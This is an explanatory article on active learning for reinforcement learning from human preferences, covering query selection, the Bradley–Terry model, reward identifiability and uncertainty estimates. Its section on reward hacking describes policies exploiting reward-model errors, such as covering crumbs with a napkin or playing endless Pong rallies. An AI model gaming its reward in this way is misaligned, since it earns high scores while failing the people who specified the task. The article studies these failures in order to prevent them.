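# Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning Without a Given Reward Function

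## Learning a task when only a person can say what is good

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, and its only measure of success is a number called the reward. An engineer usually writes the rule that computes the reward, but for some tasks nobody can. A person may recognise good behaviour on sight without having a formula for it, and then the learner can find out what the person wants only by asking. People answer slowly and get tired, so the choice of questions matters a lot. Active learning is the study of how to choose those questions.

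Take a robot that has to clean a table, an example that Christiano, Leike and colleagues used in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The state is the situation at one moment: where the arm is, where the plates and the crumbs are. An action is one small motor command. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each of several. When the robot follows its policy from a dirty table until it stops, the resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and a short piece of it, two seconds say, is a segment. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

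R(trajectory) = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

After each action, an ordinary learner receives the next state and a reward from its environment. The reward might be 1 when a crumb lands in the bin and −10 when a plate breaks. The learner does not need to know the reward function, the rule that produces these numbers, because it receives a reward at every step. In the setting studied here, the environment provides only the next state, and the reward function exists only in the person's judgment.

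If an engineer writes the missing rule by hand, the robot may score well without doing the task. A robot that earns a point for every crumb its camera no longer detects could get full marks by spreading a napkin over the mess. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites real cases of this sort, including learners that left a game early to avoid losing points. Having the person score every action is no better, since a learner that needs thousands of hours of experience would need thousands of hours of scoring. Demonstrations help when somebody can give good ones, but often nobody can. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) explains that a robot with many joints is hard to steer by remote control, and that the result may be a poor guide to what the person wants.

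### The query loop

That leaves asking about a small part of the behaviour and generalising from the answers. Most systems of this kind go round the same loop:

1. The current policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories.
2. The learner forms candidate queries from them, for instance pairs of short segments.
3. A selection rule picks one candidate, or a small batch.
4. The person answers.
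5. The learner refits its reward model, a function that estimates the reward of each state and action, to all the answers so far.
6. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the rewards that the model predicts, and the loop starts again.

Step 6 reduces the amount of human feedback needed, because the policy can take thousands of steps, each with a predicted reward, between two human answers. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agent's interactions with its environment. In their system, the policy also kept training while people were still comparing clips. One drawback is that every refit changes the rewards while the policy is still learning to earn the old ones, so the reinforcement learning algorithm has to work with a changing reward function.

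Active learning applies to step 3. The simplest selection rule draws a candidate at random, and any other rule should outperform this baseline with the same number of queries. The person or program that answers the queries is called the oracle. In most experiments it is a program with a reward function hidden from the learner, so it can answer without human effort and the experimenters can measure the true return at the end.

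### From answers to a reward model

How does "the first clip is better" turn into numbers for individual states and actions? The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the person prefers segment A to segment B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

where R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two segments. This is the logistic function of the difference R(A) − R(B). With total rewards of 3 and 2 the difference is 1, and the chance of preferring the first is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The Elo ratings of chess players work in much the same way, with the gap between two ratings predicting the chance of a win. Only the gap counts. Totals of 103 and 102 also give 73%, so comparisons alone can never fix the zero point of the reward.

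To fit the reward model, the learner minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the answers:

loss = −[ y · log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) · log P(B preferred to A) ]

Here y is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B and ½ for a tie. In the worked example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if the person chooses B. The loss also determines how strongly each answer pulls on the gap between the two totals. This pull equals the difference between the prediction and the answer, so it is 0.27 if the person picks A, as the model expected, and 0.73 if the person picks B. If the model already gives A a 99% chance and the person picks A, the pull is only 0.01. The person spends the same few seconds answering but the model barely changes, which is the basic reason for choosing questions carefully.

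People also make mistakes when the choice is obvious. The formula alone doesn't account for this, because its predicted chance of error approaches zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is chosen at random, which lowers the 73% to 71% and keeps every prediction below 95%.

Comparison is the commonest kind of query, but there are others:

- In a comparison, the person says which of two segments is better.
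- In a numerical rating, the person gives a single trajectory a score.
- In a judgment of a single state, the person looks at one moment, such as a plate at the edge of the table, and calls it good or bad.
- In a demonstration, the person performs the task, possibly from a starting point that the learner has picked.

Bıyık adds several kinds of feedback similar to the comparison, such as picking the best of many trajectories, ranking them all, or moving a slider to show how strong the preference is.

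A plain comparison between two options yields at most one bit of information. In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel, Viering and colleagues argued for ratings for this reason. They cited George Miller's 1956 review of psychological experiments, which estimated that people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits about a stimulus that varies in one dimension. They also accounted for the noise in people's ratings in their model. Researchers have mostly used comparisons instead, which Kaufmann and colleagues judge easier to give than ratings and less subject to bias and inconsistency. Because each comparison yields so little information, it matters more which ones the person is asked to make.

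### Active learning from a pool

Letting a learner choose its questions is an older idea, and its standard form comes from classification. Suppose a program has to sort messages into baseball and hockey. Unlabelled messages are plentiful, but a person has to read each one to label it. In pool-based active learning, the program trains a classifier on a few labelled messages, uses it to score every message in the unlabelled pool, and asks a person to label the one with the highest score. It then retrains and repeats. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports results for this task on 2,000 Usenet posts. After 30 labels, the classifier that chose its own posts was 81% accurate, compared with 73% for one trained on random posts.

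That experiment scored posts by uncertainty, so the program asked about the post whose estimated probability of being about baseball was closest to 0.5. A post about innings and pitchers might get 0.98, so its label would add little, while one about a team's travel budget might get 0.52 and would go to the person. Lewis and Gale (1994) named this method uncertainty sampling in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They tested it on about 319,000 newswire headlines, using categories that each covered between 0.07% and 0.5% of them. When one headline in a thousand belongs to a category, 500 random headlines will usually include no members, and a classifier can learn nothing from them. Each run therefore began with 3 known members and added 4 headlines in each of 249 rounds, for a total of 999 labels. Uncertainty sampling reduced the number of labels needed for a given effectiveness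 by a factor of up to 500.

Eight percentage points on baseball and hockey look modest by comparison. The two figures measure different things, but rarity probably explains much of the contrast. The Usenet posts were split evenly between the sports, so a randomly chosen post was already a reasonable one to ask about.

Query by committee uses several classifiers that all fit the labels so far, and the program asks about the message on which they disagree most. If five classifiers split three to two on one message and agree on another, the program asks the person about the first. The original version, by Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky in 1992, drew two classifiers at random from all those consistent with the labels and asked whenever the two disagreed. Each answer rules out some of the remaining classifiers. Lewis and Gale describe a later proof that the number of questions need grow only with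 the logarithm of the number of messages examined, while the error falls almost as fast as if a person had labelled every message. The proof assumes that the answers are noise-free and that one of the candidate classifiers is perfect, and neither assumption is safe when a person compares two clips of a robot.

Both methods tend to pick outliers. Settles notes that the most uncertain item in a pool may be unlike all the others, and knowing its label then does little to help predict theirs.

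### The first learners to choose their questions about behaviour

Two research groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011, and work on choosing the queries followed within a year. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the learner showed the expert one new trajectory at a time, and the expert ranked it against the best so far. The learner chose the next policy to show by estimating how good the better of the two trajectories would be, averaged over the scoring rules that fitted all earlier rankings. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) applied query by committee to behaviour. Its learner kept a posterior, a probability distribution over the policies the expert might have in mind given the answers so far. It drew two policies from this distribution, ran both from the same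 state, and showed the two short runs to the expert if they differed enough. In 2014, a robot hand built by Daniel and colleagues learned to grasp a box from numerical ratings, and it asked for a rating only when its reward estimate was uncertain.

Akrour and colleagues reached competent policies with about two dozen rankings on two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car out of a valley and setting drug doses for a cancer patient. A program acted as the expert. After about 15 rankings, their method caught up with one that had been given an expert trajectory at the start. But they compared their selection rule with random choice only on an artificial ranking problem, where it did better, though its advantage shrank as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100.

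Wilson and colleagues ran the comparison on control tasks, again with a simulated expert. On the car problem, random selection needed more than 500 queries to match 50 from their more selective method, which searched a set of candidate pairs for the one whose answer would change the posterior most. Many different policies produce nearly identical motion on this problem, so the two runs in a random pair tended to be hard to tell apart. The selective method also clearly helped with balancing a pole on a cart. It had little room to improve on random selection for a two-link robot that swings itself into a handstand, because 25 random queries already sufficed. It also helped little with balancing a bicycle, because every run started near balance, where bad policies soon became obvious and random pairs were therefore informative too.

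However, the factor of ten may overstate the benefit of selecting well among candidates. The random method drew its policies from the prior, the distribution before any answers, while the selective method drew its candidates from the updated posterior. Some of the gain may therefore have come from having better candidates.

The grasping robot's reward model was a Gaussian process, a regression method that attaches an error bar to each prediction. After every round of 15 grasps, the learner picked the grasp most likely to improve on the best so far. It requested a rating only if that grasp was unrated and the error bar was more than three times the estimated noise in the person's ratings. Each trial ran to 150 grasps. The first took 6 ratings and the second 12, and in both the robot learned to lift the box and keep it the right way up. A few ratings can therefore be enough, but Daniel and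 colleagues did not test the same number of ratings on randomly chosen grasps, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed. The third trial took 27 ratings. Partway through, a joint in the robot's thumb failed and the grasps that had earned high ratings stopped working. The robot began to try others, for which the reward model had no nearby ratings, and requests to the expert rose sharply until the robot had learned a new way to hold the box.

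## How this differs from labelling items in a fixed pool

An ordinary reinforcement learner explores by trying an action and observing the reward. If the table-cleaning robot has never swept crumbs with the side of its hand, it can sweep once and see whether the reward goes up. It learns what the movement does to the table and how much reward the result earns. Without a reward, the robot can still see where the crumbs went, but if the crumbs land on the floor, it can't see whether the person minds.

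The learner must still explore, since it can seldom ask about behaviour it has never produced or imagined. Imagination is of limited help because it relies on a model fitted to past experience, which is least reliable for actions the learner has not tried. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured what exploration adds on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. Their learner plans by imagining trajectories and gives a bonus to those whose outcome or reward it is unsure about. With the rule for picking comparisons held constant, this bonus raised the average success rate over training from 62.6% to 69.3%. The effect varied by task. Success at opening a drawer rose from 44% to 68%, while success at unlocking a door fell from 85% to 76%. The average is a rough estimate, since there were as few as five runs per task.

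The same measure of uncertainty can also guide both exploration and the choice of questions. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) fitted several reward models, called an ensemble, to the same answers and gave the policy a bonus for visiting states where the models disagreed. The bonus reduced the number of answers and the amount of experience the learner needed on simulated manipulation tasks.

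### The learner's own behaviour makes the pool

The 2,000 Usenet posts about baseball and hockey existed before the classifier did, and they would have been the same posts whatever it learned.

A robot's pool consists of what the robot has done. Suppose its early policy only pushes crumbs around the left half of the table. Ten thousand clips of this may show which pushes are better, but none shows the arm lifting a plate, so no selection rule can choose a clip of that. This is one reason *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019) found that the benefit of choosing questions depends on how often the agent generates informative trajectories.

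Selective sampling is closer to this setting. The learner works online and decides whether to request a label as each item arrives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) contrasts this with pool-based active learning. A spam filter's decisions don't normally change which emails arrive next, but the robot's decisions affect later clips because each answer helps shape the policy that produces them. If the first few answers happen to favour fast movements, the policy may stop producing slow, careful ones before anyone has compared them. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this in Atari games by fitting the reward model to clips from an untrained policy before reinforcement learning began, to reduce the risk of irreversibly learning a bad policy.

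### Pairs of segments and sums of rewards

A classifier with 10,000 unlabelled messages has 10,000 possible questions. A learner with 10,000 segments has

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

possible comparisons. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison, so at four seconds each a person would need more than six years without a break. Most of those answers would be redundant. If the person never made mistakes, a sorting algorithm could rank all 10,000 segments with about 120,000 comparisons, and a reward model that generalises from one segment to similar ones needs far fewer.

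Even scoring all the candidates can take too much computation. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many random pairs as they needed and kept the ones on which their ensemble disagreed most, so 700 questions came from about 7,000 candidates. A learner also can't score each segment once and combine the scores, because a segment's usefulness depends on its partner. For example, a clip of a clean sweep makes a poor question when paired with a clip of a breaking plate, because the answer is obvious, but it may make a good one when paired with a slightly slower sweep.

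The answer is also harder to use than a label. A label such as "hockey" describes the message that the person read, but "the first clip is better" compares sums of rewards over many steps. Suppose that in clip A the arm picks up a crumb, which is worth 2, and then nudges a plate towards the edge of the table, which is worth −1. In clip B the arm stays still, which is worth 0. The person prefers A. A reward model with no earlier training raises its estimate of A's total, but the answer doesn't indicate which step made A better, so the model may raise its estimate for the nudge as well as for the crumb. Correcting this takes another comparison, such as one between a nudge alone and an arm that stays still. The problem is worse when the person compares whole episodes, and *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) treats learning from one bit per episode, with no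 direct information about any single step, as the key difficulty.

Shorter clips would show more precisely which behaviour earned the person's preference, but they take more of the person's time. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. In the robotics tasks, getting the same results from single frames would have taken many more comparisons. The researchers settled on clips of one to two seconds.

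### Rewards that no answer can tell apart

If two classifiers disagree about a message, a person can resolve the disagreement by labelling it. Two reward functions, however, can disagree about every state and still predict the same answer to every comparison. For example, adding 3 to the reward of every step raises the totals of two 50-step segments by 150 each, so the predicted answer stays the same. No number of comparisons between segments of equal length can reveal the added constant.

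Usually nobody needs to know the constant. If every run lasts the same number of steps, it raises every policy's return equally, so the best policy remains the best. The constant does matter when the policy can affect the length of the run. If a run ends once the table is clean, an extra 3 points per step rewards the robot for delaying. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their tasks for a related reason. The moment an episode ends can reveal what the task is. For example, if episodes end when a robot falls over, the robot can learn something about falling without asking anyone.

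Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far this ambiguity extends. Besides constants, it includes a change called potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be 1 while the robot holds a sponge and 0 otherwise, and ignore discounting. Potential shaping with Φ then adds a point when the robot picks up the sponge and subtracts one when it puts the sponge down, so the total reward doesn't change for a run that starts and ends with an empty hand. Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons of complete trajectories, under Bradley–Terry noise, determine the reward except for potential shaping with Φ equal in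 all starting states, and except for the rewards of transitions the learner can never reach. If the person can also compare fragments of any length, including a single step against nothing, the answers determine the reward of every possible transition. Both results assume unlimited answers and a correct model of the person's mistakes.

A person who makes no mistakes gives less information. Suppose the robot can clear one item per run, either a crumb worth 1 or a plate worth either 2 or 100. An error-free person prefers the plate in both cases, so the robot can't tell from the answers whether it is worth 2 or 100. If the robot then has to choose between clearing the crumb for certain and a 10% chance of clearing the plate, the best policy depends on the plate's value, because the gamble is worth 0.2 in one case and 10 in the other. A person who errs as the Bradley–Terry model assumes would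 pick the plate over the crumb 73% of the time if it were worth 2, and practically always if it were worth 100. Skalse and colleagues therefore list error-free comparisons as an exception to their finding that most of the ambiguity is harmless for finding the best policy. This matters when interpreting experiments because simulated oracles often answer without error, as Christiano and colleagues' did.

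The harmless cases also start to matter when the environment changes. In a simulator where plates cannot break, any reward value for breaking a plate fits the answers equally well. On a real table, the robot would act on whatever value the reward model happened to assign to breaking one.

Some disagreement between reward models isn't worth asking about. Two models whose rewards differ by a constant disagree about every state, but they predict the same answer to any comparison of equal-length segments, so no such comparison would reduce their disagreement. A rule for selecting questions should therefore compare the answers the models predict, or put their rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

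### How the policy exploits the model's mistakes

A classifier that confuses a few hockey posts with baseball posts will keep confusing about the same share of them, but a reward model's mistakes can come to matter more because the policy is trained to maximise the model's output. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours with true returns of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The reward model is exactly right about 99 of them, but it gives the behaviour worth 5 a score of 120. It still ranks 98% of pairs correctly, getting only 94 of 4,950 wrong. A policy that maximises the predicted return chooses the overrated behaviour every time and earns 5 instead of 99.

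This is reward hacking: the policy gets a high score from the reward model while failing at what the person wanted. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one under strong pressure to maximise it, and describes it as the inevitable result of optimising against a compressed version of what people want. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues instead that compression alone doesn't prove that hacking must occur. The example supports the second view because the harm depends heavily on the direction of the error. The policy loses nothing if the model scores the behaviour worth 60 at 0, and even if the model scores the best behaviour at 0, the policy picks the next best and loses only one point.

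An overrated behaviour can harm training even if its predicted score isn't the highest. Policies usually improve gradually, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a mediocre score for a bad output can make training stall. If the policy's average predicted score is 40 and the model gives a bad behaviour 70, the policy may drift towards that behaviour and linger there, even though the model correctly ranks the best behaviour first.

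Random questions at the start are unlikely to expose the error. If the untrained policy produces all 100 behaviours equally often, only about one random comparison in 50 includes the overrated one. After training, the policy may produce it in every run. So the learner has to keep requesting comparisons as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the comparisons at the beginning instead. In Pong, some of the resulting policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

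Asking about the current policy's behaviour shows the person the error, but a comparison also needs a contrast. If every run shows the same overrated behaviour, comparing two of them teaches the model almost nothing. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) therefore compares runs of the optimised policy with runs of a separate reference policy. The method starts from a human-written reward function and learns a correction from the answers. In traffic control, for instance, a reward for high average speed can lead cars to block motorway on-ramps, and lowering the reward of a few transitions may be enough to stop this. On a set of tasks built to provoke reward hacking, the method matched or beat learning a reward from scratch and needed substantially fewer comparisons. It requires a usable initial reward function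 and a reference policy. More repairs may also be needed, because the policy then optimises the corrected reward and may exploit another error.

### Two budgets

Pool-based active learning measures cost by the number of labels, because unlabelled items are nearly free. A reinforcement learner needs environment steps as well as human answers, and their relative cost depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of computing for one Atari game cost about $25, while 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. At those prices, halving the number of questions saves little if it doubles the training time. Each step costs more on a physical robot, which wears out and needs supervision.

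Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the two budgets can grow at very different rates. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the number of crumbs left and the distance of each plate from the edge. For a learner that must come within ε of the best return, with S states and A actions, the requirements are roughly

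trajectory pairs: (S²·A·d + κ²·d²) / ε²

human answers: κ²·d² / ε²

leaving out logarithms and some other factors. An earlier algorithm needed the larger number of both. If a finer camera doubles the number of states, the robot may need up to four times as much experience but no more answers, because it can learn how the world moves without a person.

If the reward has no simple structure and every state-action pair needs its own weight, d equals S × A and the number of answers still grows with the number of states. The factor κ can also be large, because it grows exponentially with the largest total reward a trajectory can earn. When one trajectory's total reward is 10 points higher than the other's, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the person will choose the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons, so the answers give very little information about the size of the difference.

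Some researchers combine queries and interaction with the environment into one measure by subtracting a penalty for each query from the learner's reward. Others measure the two separately. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) also considers computing time, and its algorithm requests a comparison only when it is very uncertain which trajectory the person would prefer. An experiment that reports only the number of queries may therefore leave out heavy use of interaction or computing time.

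### Return instead of accuracy

Kaufmann and colleagues describe the main aim of active learning as quickly reducing epistemic uncertainty about a model's predictions, which is the part of the uncertainty that more answers would remove. This is close to what the user of a classifier wants, but in reinforcement learning the user wants a good policy. The usual measure is regret, the best possible policy's return minus the learned policy's return.

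A more accurate reward model can lead to higher regret. The reward model that overrated one behaviour predicted 98% of comparisons correctly and led to a regret of 94. A model that put the best behaviour first and ranked the other 99 at random would predict only about 51% correctly, but its regret would be 0. Real reward models are less extreme, but Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulation where a swimming robot had to stop at a goal in a corridor. Questions aimed at differences between good policies led to much better policies than the alternatives did, without necessarily making the reward model more accurate overall.

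Regret is hard to measure. To test a selection rule, researchers have to train a policy on the reward model it produces, and repeat the training several times because reinforcement learning results vary from run to run. Nabail and colleagues used 5 to 15 runs per task. Researchers also need a true reward function to compute the return, and none exists outside an experiment. When Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips, they could judge the result only by watching it.

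### Other problems with indirect observations

Bayesian optimisation also uses a model to choose measurements when only a few are practical. A baker looking for the best oven temperature might bake a loaf, taste it, update a model of how taste depends on temperature, and use the model to choose the next temperature. Each tasting directly measures what the baker wants to maximise. The problem was nearly the same for the robot hand that learned to grasp a box from ratings, because the person rated whole grasps. Lindner and colleagues consider the general problem significantly harder, because answers about single states or short clips give only indirect information about a policy's value.

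A better match is partial monitoring, a family of problems in which the learner doesn't observe its own payoff. A shop that sets a price sees whether the customer buys, for example, but never learns the highest price that customer would have paid. The return of a policy π is

G(π) = f₁·r₁ + f₂·r₂ + f₃·r₃ + …

where f₁ is how often the policy is expected to visit state 1, with later visits discounted, and r₁ is that state's unknown reward. Suppose that one policy visits three states 2, 1 and 0 times and another visits them 2, 0 and 1 times. Their returns differ by r₂ − r₃, so comparing the second state with the third bears directly on which policy is better, although neither return is known.

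Lindner and colleagues proved that the task is a transductive linear bandit, where the learner measures items from one set to find the best item in another. Their proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the list of policies is fixed, and that each answer is a noisy weighted sum of rewards. Yes-or-no comparisons fit the last assumption only approximately. Lindner and colleagues also judge the learner only by the quality of its final policy, whereas most work on partial monitoring counts the losses made along the way. Ignoring those losses is reasonable in a simulator, but less so for a robot that can cause damage while it learns.

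### When the pool really is fixed

Sometimes the trajectories exist before the first question. The learner may have only a set of recordings, or the experimenters may prepare the candidates in advance. In a driving simulation, Lindner and colleagues drew 200 reward functions at random, trained a policy for each, and used all 19,900 pairs of these policies as candidate queries. The algorithm of Zhan and colleagues also explores first. It chooses pairs of policies whose features differ in ways that earlier pairs did not cover, then sends all the trajectory pairs to people, who can answer in parallel without waiting for the robot.

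Methods for pool-based active learning apply to a fixed set of recordings with little change, once the learner treats each pair to be compared as an item. The person's answers no longer affect which pairs are available, and the experience has already been collected. However, the learner can't ask about anything the recordings lack. Ijju (2023), in *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying*, notes that when comparisons come from a dataset that never changes, the improvement depends heavily on the original data.

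A fixed pool doesn't protect the policy from the reward model's errors. The 100 behaviours in the earlier example were a fixed set, and the policy still picked the one that the model overrated. The problem reduces to the standard active learning problem only if the aim is to predict preferences about trajectories like the recorded ones. A policy trained on the resulting reward model can move away from the recordings into behaviour that nobody has compared, as the policies that played endless rallies in Pong did.

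## Measuring how unsure the learned reward is

To choose useful questions, the learner needs to estimate where its reward model may be wrong. The predicted preference doesn't show this. Suppose the model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred in two different comparisons. In the first comparison, the robot wipes the table with a cloth in one clip and sweeps it by hand in the other, and nobody has answered a question about cloths yet. In the second, both clips show nearly the same sweep, and the person has already judged many like it.

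The first prediction is 50% because the learner has too little information. Half of the reward functions that fit the earlier answers might give the cloth a 90% chance and the other half 10%, so a single answer would be strong evidence against one half. This kind of uncertainty is called epistemic. In the second comparison, between the two sweeps, every reward function that fits the answers predicts 50% because the clips are equally good. The person's choice is effectively random, and a hundred more answers wouldn't make it predictable. This unpredictability in the answer itself is called aleatoric uncertainty.

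If a preference for the first clip counts as 1 and a preference for the second as 0, the variance of the answer splits into these two parts:

total variance = variance of p + average of p·(1 − p)

cloth against hand: 0.25 = 0.16 + 0.09

sweep against sweep: 0.25 = 0 + 0.25

Here p is the chance of a 1 under one reward function, and the variance and the average are taken over all the reward functions that fit the data. The variance of p is the epistemic part. Uncertainty sampling uses only the total, so it would rank the two questions equally.

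Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a coin to illustrate the difference between uncertainty about an estimate and randomness in the outcome. If heads and tails keep coming up equally often, more tosses make the estimate of the coin's bias more precise, but the next toss remains 50/50. A network trained to reproduce the spread of the tosses would therefore not help decide whether to toss again. The learner needs a posterior over reward functions, or an approximation to one, to compute the score that ranks the questions.

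### Simple reward models

The most direct approach assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as crumbs cleared and plates pushed towards the edge. The learner stores a sample of perhaps a hundred weight vectors from the posterior. For example, two of them might fit the earlier answers equally well and both give 1 point per crumb, but one subtracts 1 point for a push and the other subtracts 3. The person then prefers a clip with two crumbs cleared and one push to a clip in which the arm stays still. The preferred clip scores 1 under the first vector and −1 under the second, so the probability of this answer was 73% under the first and 27% under the second. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two vectors shift from even to 73:27.

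In practice, the learner draws a new sample of weight vectors after each answer using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits vectors in proportion to their posterior probability. This works well for a few weights but becomes very slow for the thousands or millions in a neural network.

A linear model also needs the right features. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, had a robot arm learn a version of mini-golf with eight targets of different value. A linear reward would need several features, such as the distance to each target, whereas a nonlinear one needs only the speed and angle of the shot. If the features can't represent what the person wants, the posterior still narrows as answers come in, and the learner becomes confident in the wrong reward.

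Bıyık and colleagues therefore used a Gaussian process, the same kind of model used to choose when the grasping robot asked for a rating. It stores an estimated reward for every trajectory the person has compared and a table of covariances, which measure how much the errors in any two estimates vary together. Trajectories with similar features have a high covariance, so an answer about one also changes the estimate for the other. After N answers, the table has 2N rows and 2N columns. Unlike ratings with Gaussian noise, comparisons make the posterior non-Gaussian, so after each answer Bıyık and colleagues find the most probable rewards and fit a new Gaussian around them. They also fix the reward of one arbitrary point at zero, because comparisons can't determine a constant added to every reward.

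The main limitation of a Gaussian process is that its computation grows with the cube of the number of answers, so twice as many answers take eight times the work. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025), a Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons on a standard ten-dimensional optimisation problem, while a neural reward model completed all 4,000. The failure may be due more to that implementation than to the method, since a covariance table for the 1,300 points in those 650 comparisons takes up only about 14 megabytes. The other limitation is the number of features, which Bıyık and colleagues assume to be small. Their driving simulation used four, including speed and the distance to the other car.

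### Ensembles of neural networks

A neural network can learn its own features, but it normally yields only one estimate of the reward. An ensemble uses several networks, usually between three and ten, which start from different random weights and often train on different random selections of the answers. Their predictions should be similar where the answers determine the reward, but may differ elsewhere because the networks can generalise in different ways. The learner uses the spread of these predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty. It has to update every network after each new answer, so five networks take about five times as much computation as one.

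Five networks are also a small sample. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a variance estimated from five networks has a relative error of about 71%. By the same formula, an error of 10% would take 201 networks. When a learner ranks thousands of candidate questions by how much five networks disagree, some will rank at the top by chance.

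Dropout can replace an ensemble and takes less computation. It randomly switches off parts of a single network, and the learner treats the resulting predictions as if they came from an ensemble. Osband and colleagues proved that the spread of these predictions doesn't depend on how often the same data occur. If the person gave the same set of answers ten times, epistemic uncertainty ought to fall, but the dropout estimate would stay the same.

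### Disagreement about scores and disagreement about the preference

Suppose three members of an ensemble score segments A and B as (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4). Their scores for A have a standard deviation of 2, and so do their scores for B. But the members differ only by a constant, so they all predict the same 73% chance that the person will prefer A. The relevant quantity is the variance of the difference:

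Var(R(A) − R(B)) = Var(R(A)) + Var(R(B)) − 2·Cov(R(A), R(B))

For these three members, the variance of the difference is 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. If two members instead score the segments as (1, 0) and (0, 1), each segment's variance is only 0.5, but the covariance is −0.5, so the difference has a variance of 2. One member predicts a 73% chance that the first segment is preferred and the other predicts 27%, so an answer would help to decide between them.

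A Gaussian process stores the covariance, and Bıyık and colleagues use this formula when they score a question. Methods that attach a separate error bar to each reward discard the covariance. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty estimates for language reward models, computes the range of a predicted preference by pairing the top of one reward's interval with the bottom of the other's. For the three members above, intervals of one standard deviation would put A between 1 and 5 and B between 0 and 4. The difference could then be anything from −3 to 5, and the predicted preference anything from 5% to 99%, even though all three members predict 73%.

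To limit this effect, *RewardUQ* trained its ensembles with a penalty on the square of R(A) + R(B). The penalty would pull all three members towards (0.5, −0.5), where they agree on the scores as well as the preference.

### Random networks that never train

An ensemble's members can also agree too much, because nothing forces them to differ where there are no answers to train on. Osband and colleagues describe a learner that has only ever received rewards of zero. Its networks may all come to predict zero everywhere, including in states it has never visited, and the ensemble would then show no uncertainty about those states.

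They pair each member with a second network that has random weights and never trains. The prediction of member k is the sum of the two:

R_k(s) = f_k(s) + p_k(s)

Training adjusts only f_k, so that the sum fits the answers. Suppose one member's fixed network gives wiping with a cloth 2 points and another's gives it −1. Until somebody answers a question about cloths, training does little to cancel this difference, and the two members' predictions continue to differ. Once answers arrive, training adjusts each f_k to offset its fixed network, and the predictions converge. Each prediction requires one extra pass through a network.

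Osband and colleagues proved that every ensemble member is an exact sample from the posterior if the model is linear, the noise is Gaussian and each member trains on data with fresh noise added. The proof doesn't cover neural networks or yes-or-no comparisons, where the evidence is experimental. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) reports that the fixed networks were crucial for improving an ensemble's joint predictions, which cover several inputs at once and so show whether its errors on them are linked. In that test, however, the fixed networks came from the same random process that generated the data. Nobody can sample from the process that generates a person's preferences, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

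The ensembles in RewardUQ use a milder version, a penalty that keeps each member's weights close to their random starting values. Osband and colleagues tried a similar method that pulls the weights towards a random draw, but the fixed networks did significantly better.

### An error bar for the last layer

The Laplace approximation needs only one trained network. Near the best weights, the loss rises steeply in directions where a small change would contradict the answers, and stays flat in directions that the answers don't constrain. The method measures this curvature and treats the posterior as a Gaussian that is narrow in the steep directions.

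Cercola and colleagues apply this to the last layer only, which turns the network's internal features into a reward. If d is the difference between the features of the two segments in a comparison, and p the predicted chance of preferring the first, the curvature is

H = λ·I + the sum over all answers of p·(1 − p)·d·dᵀ

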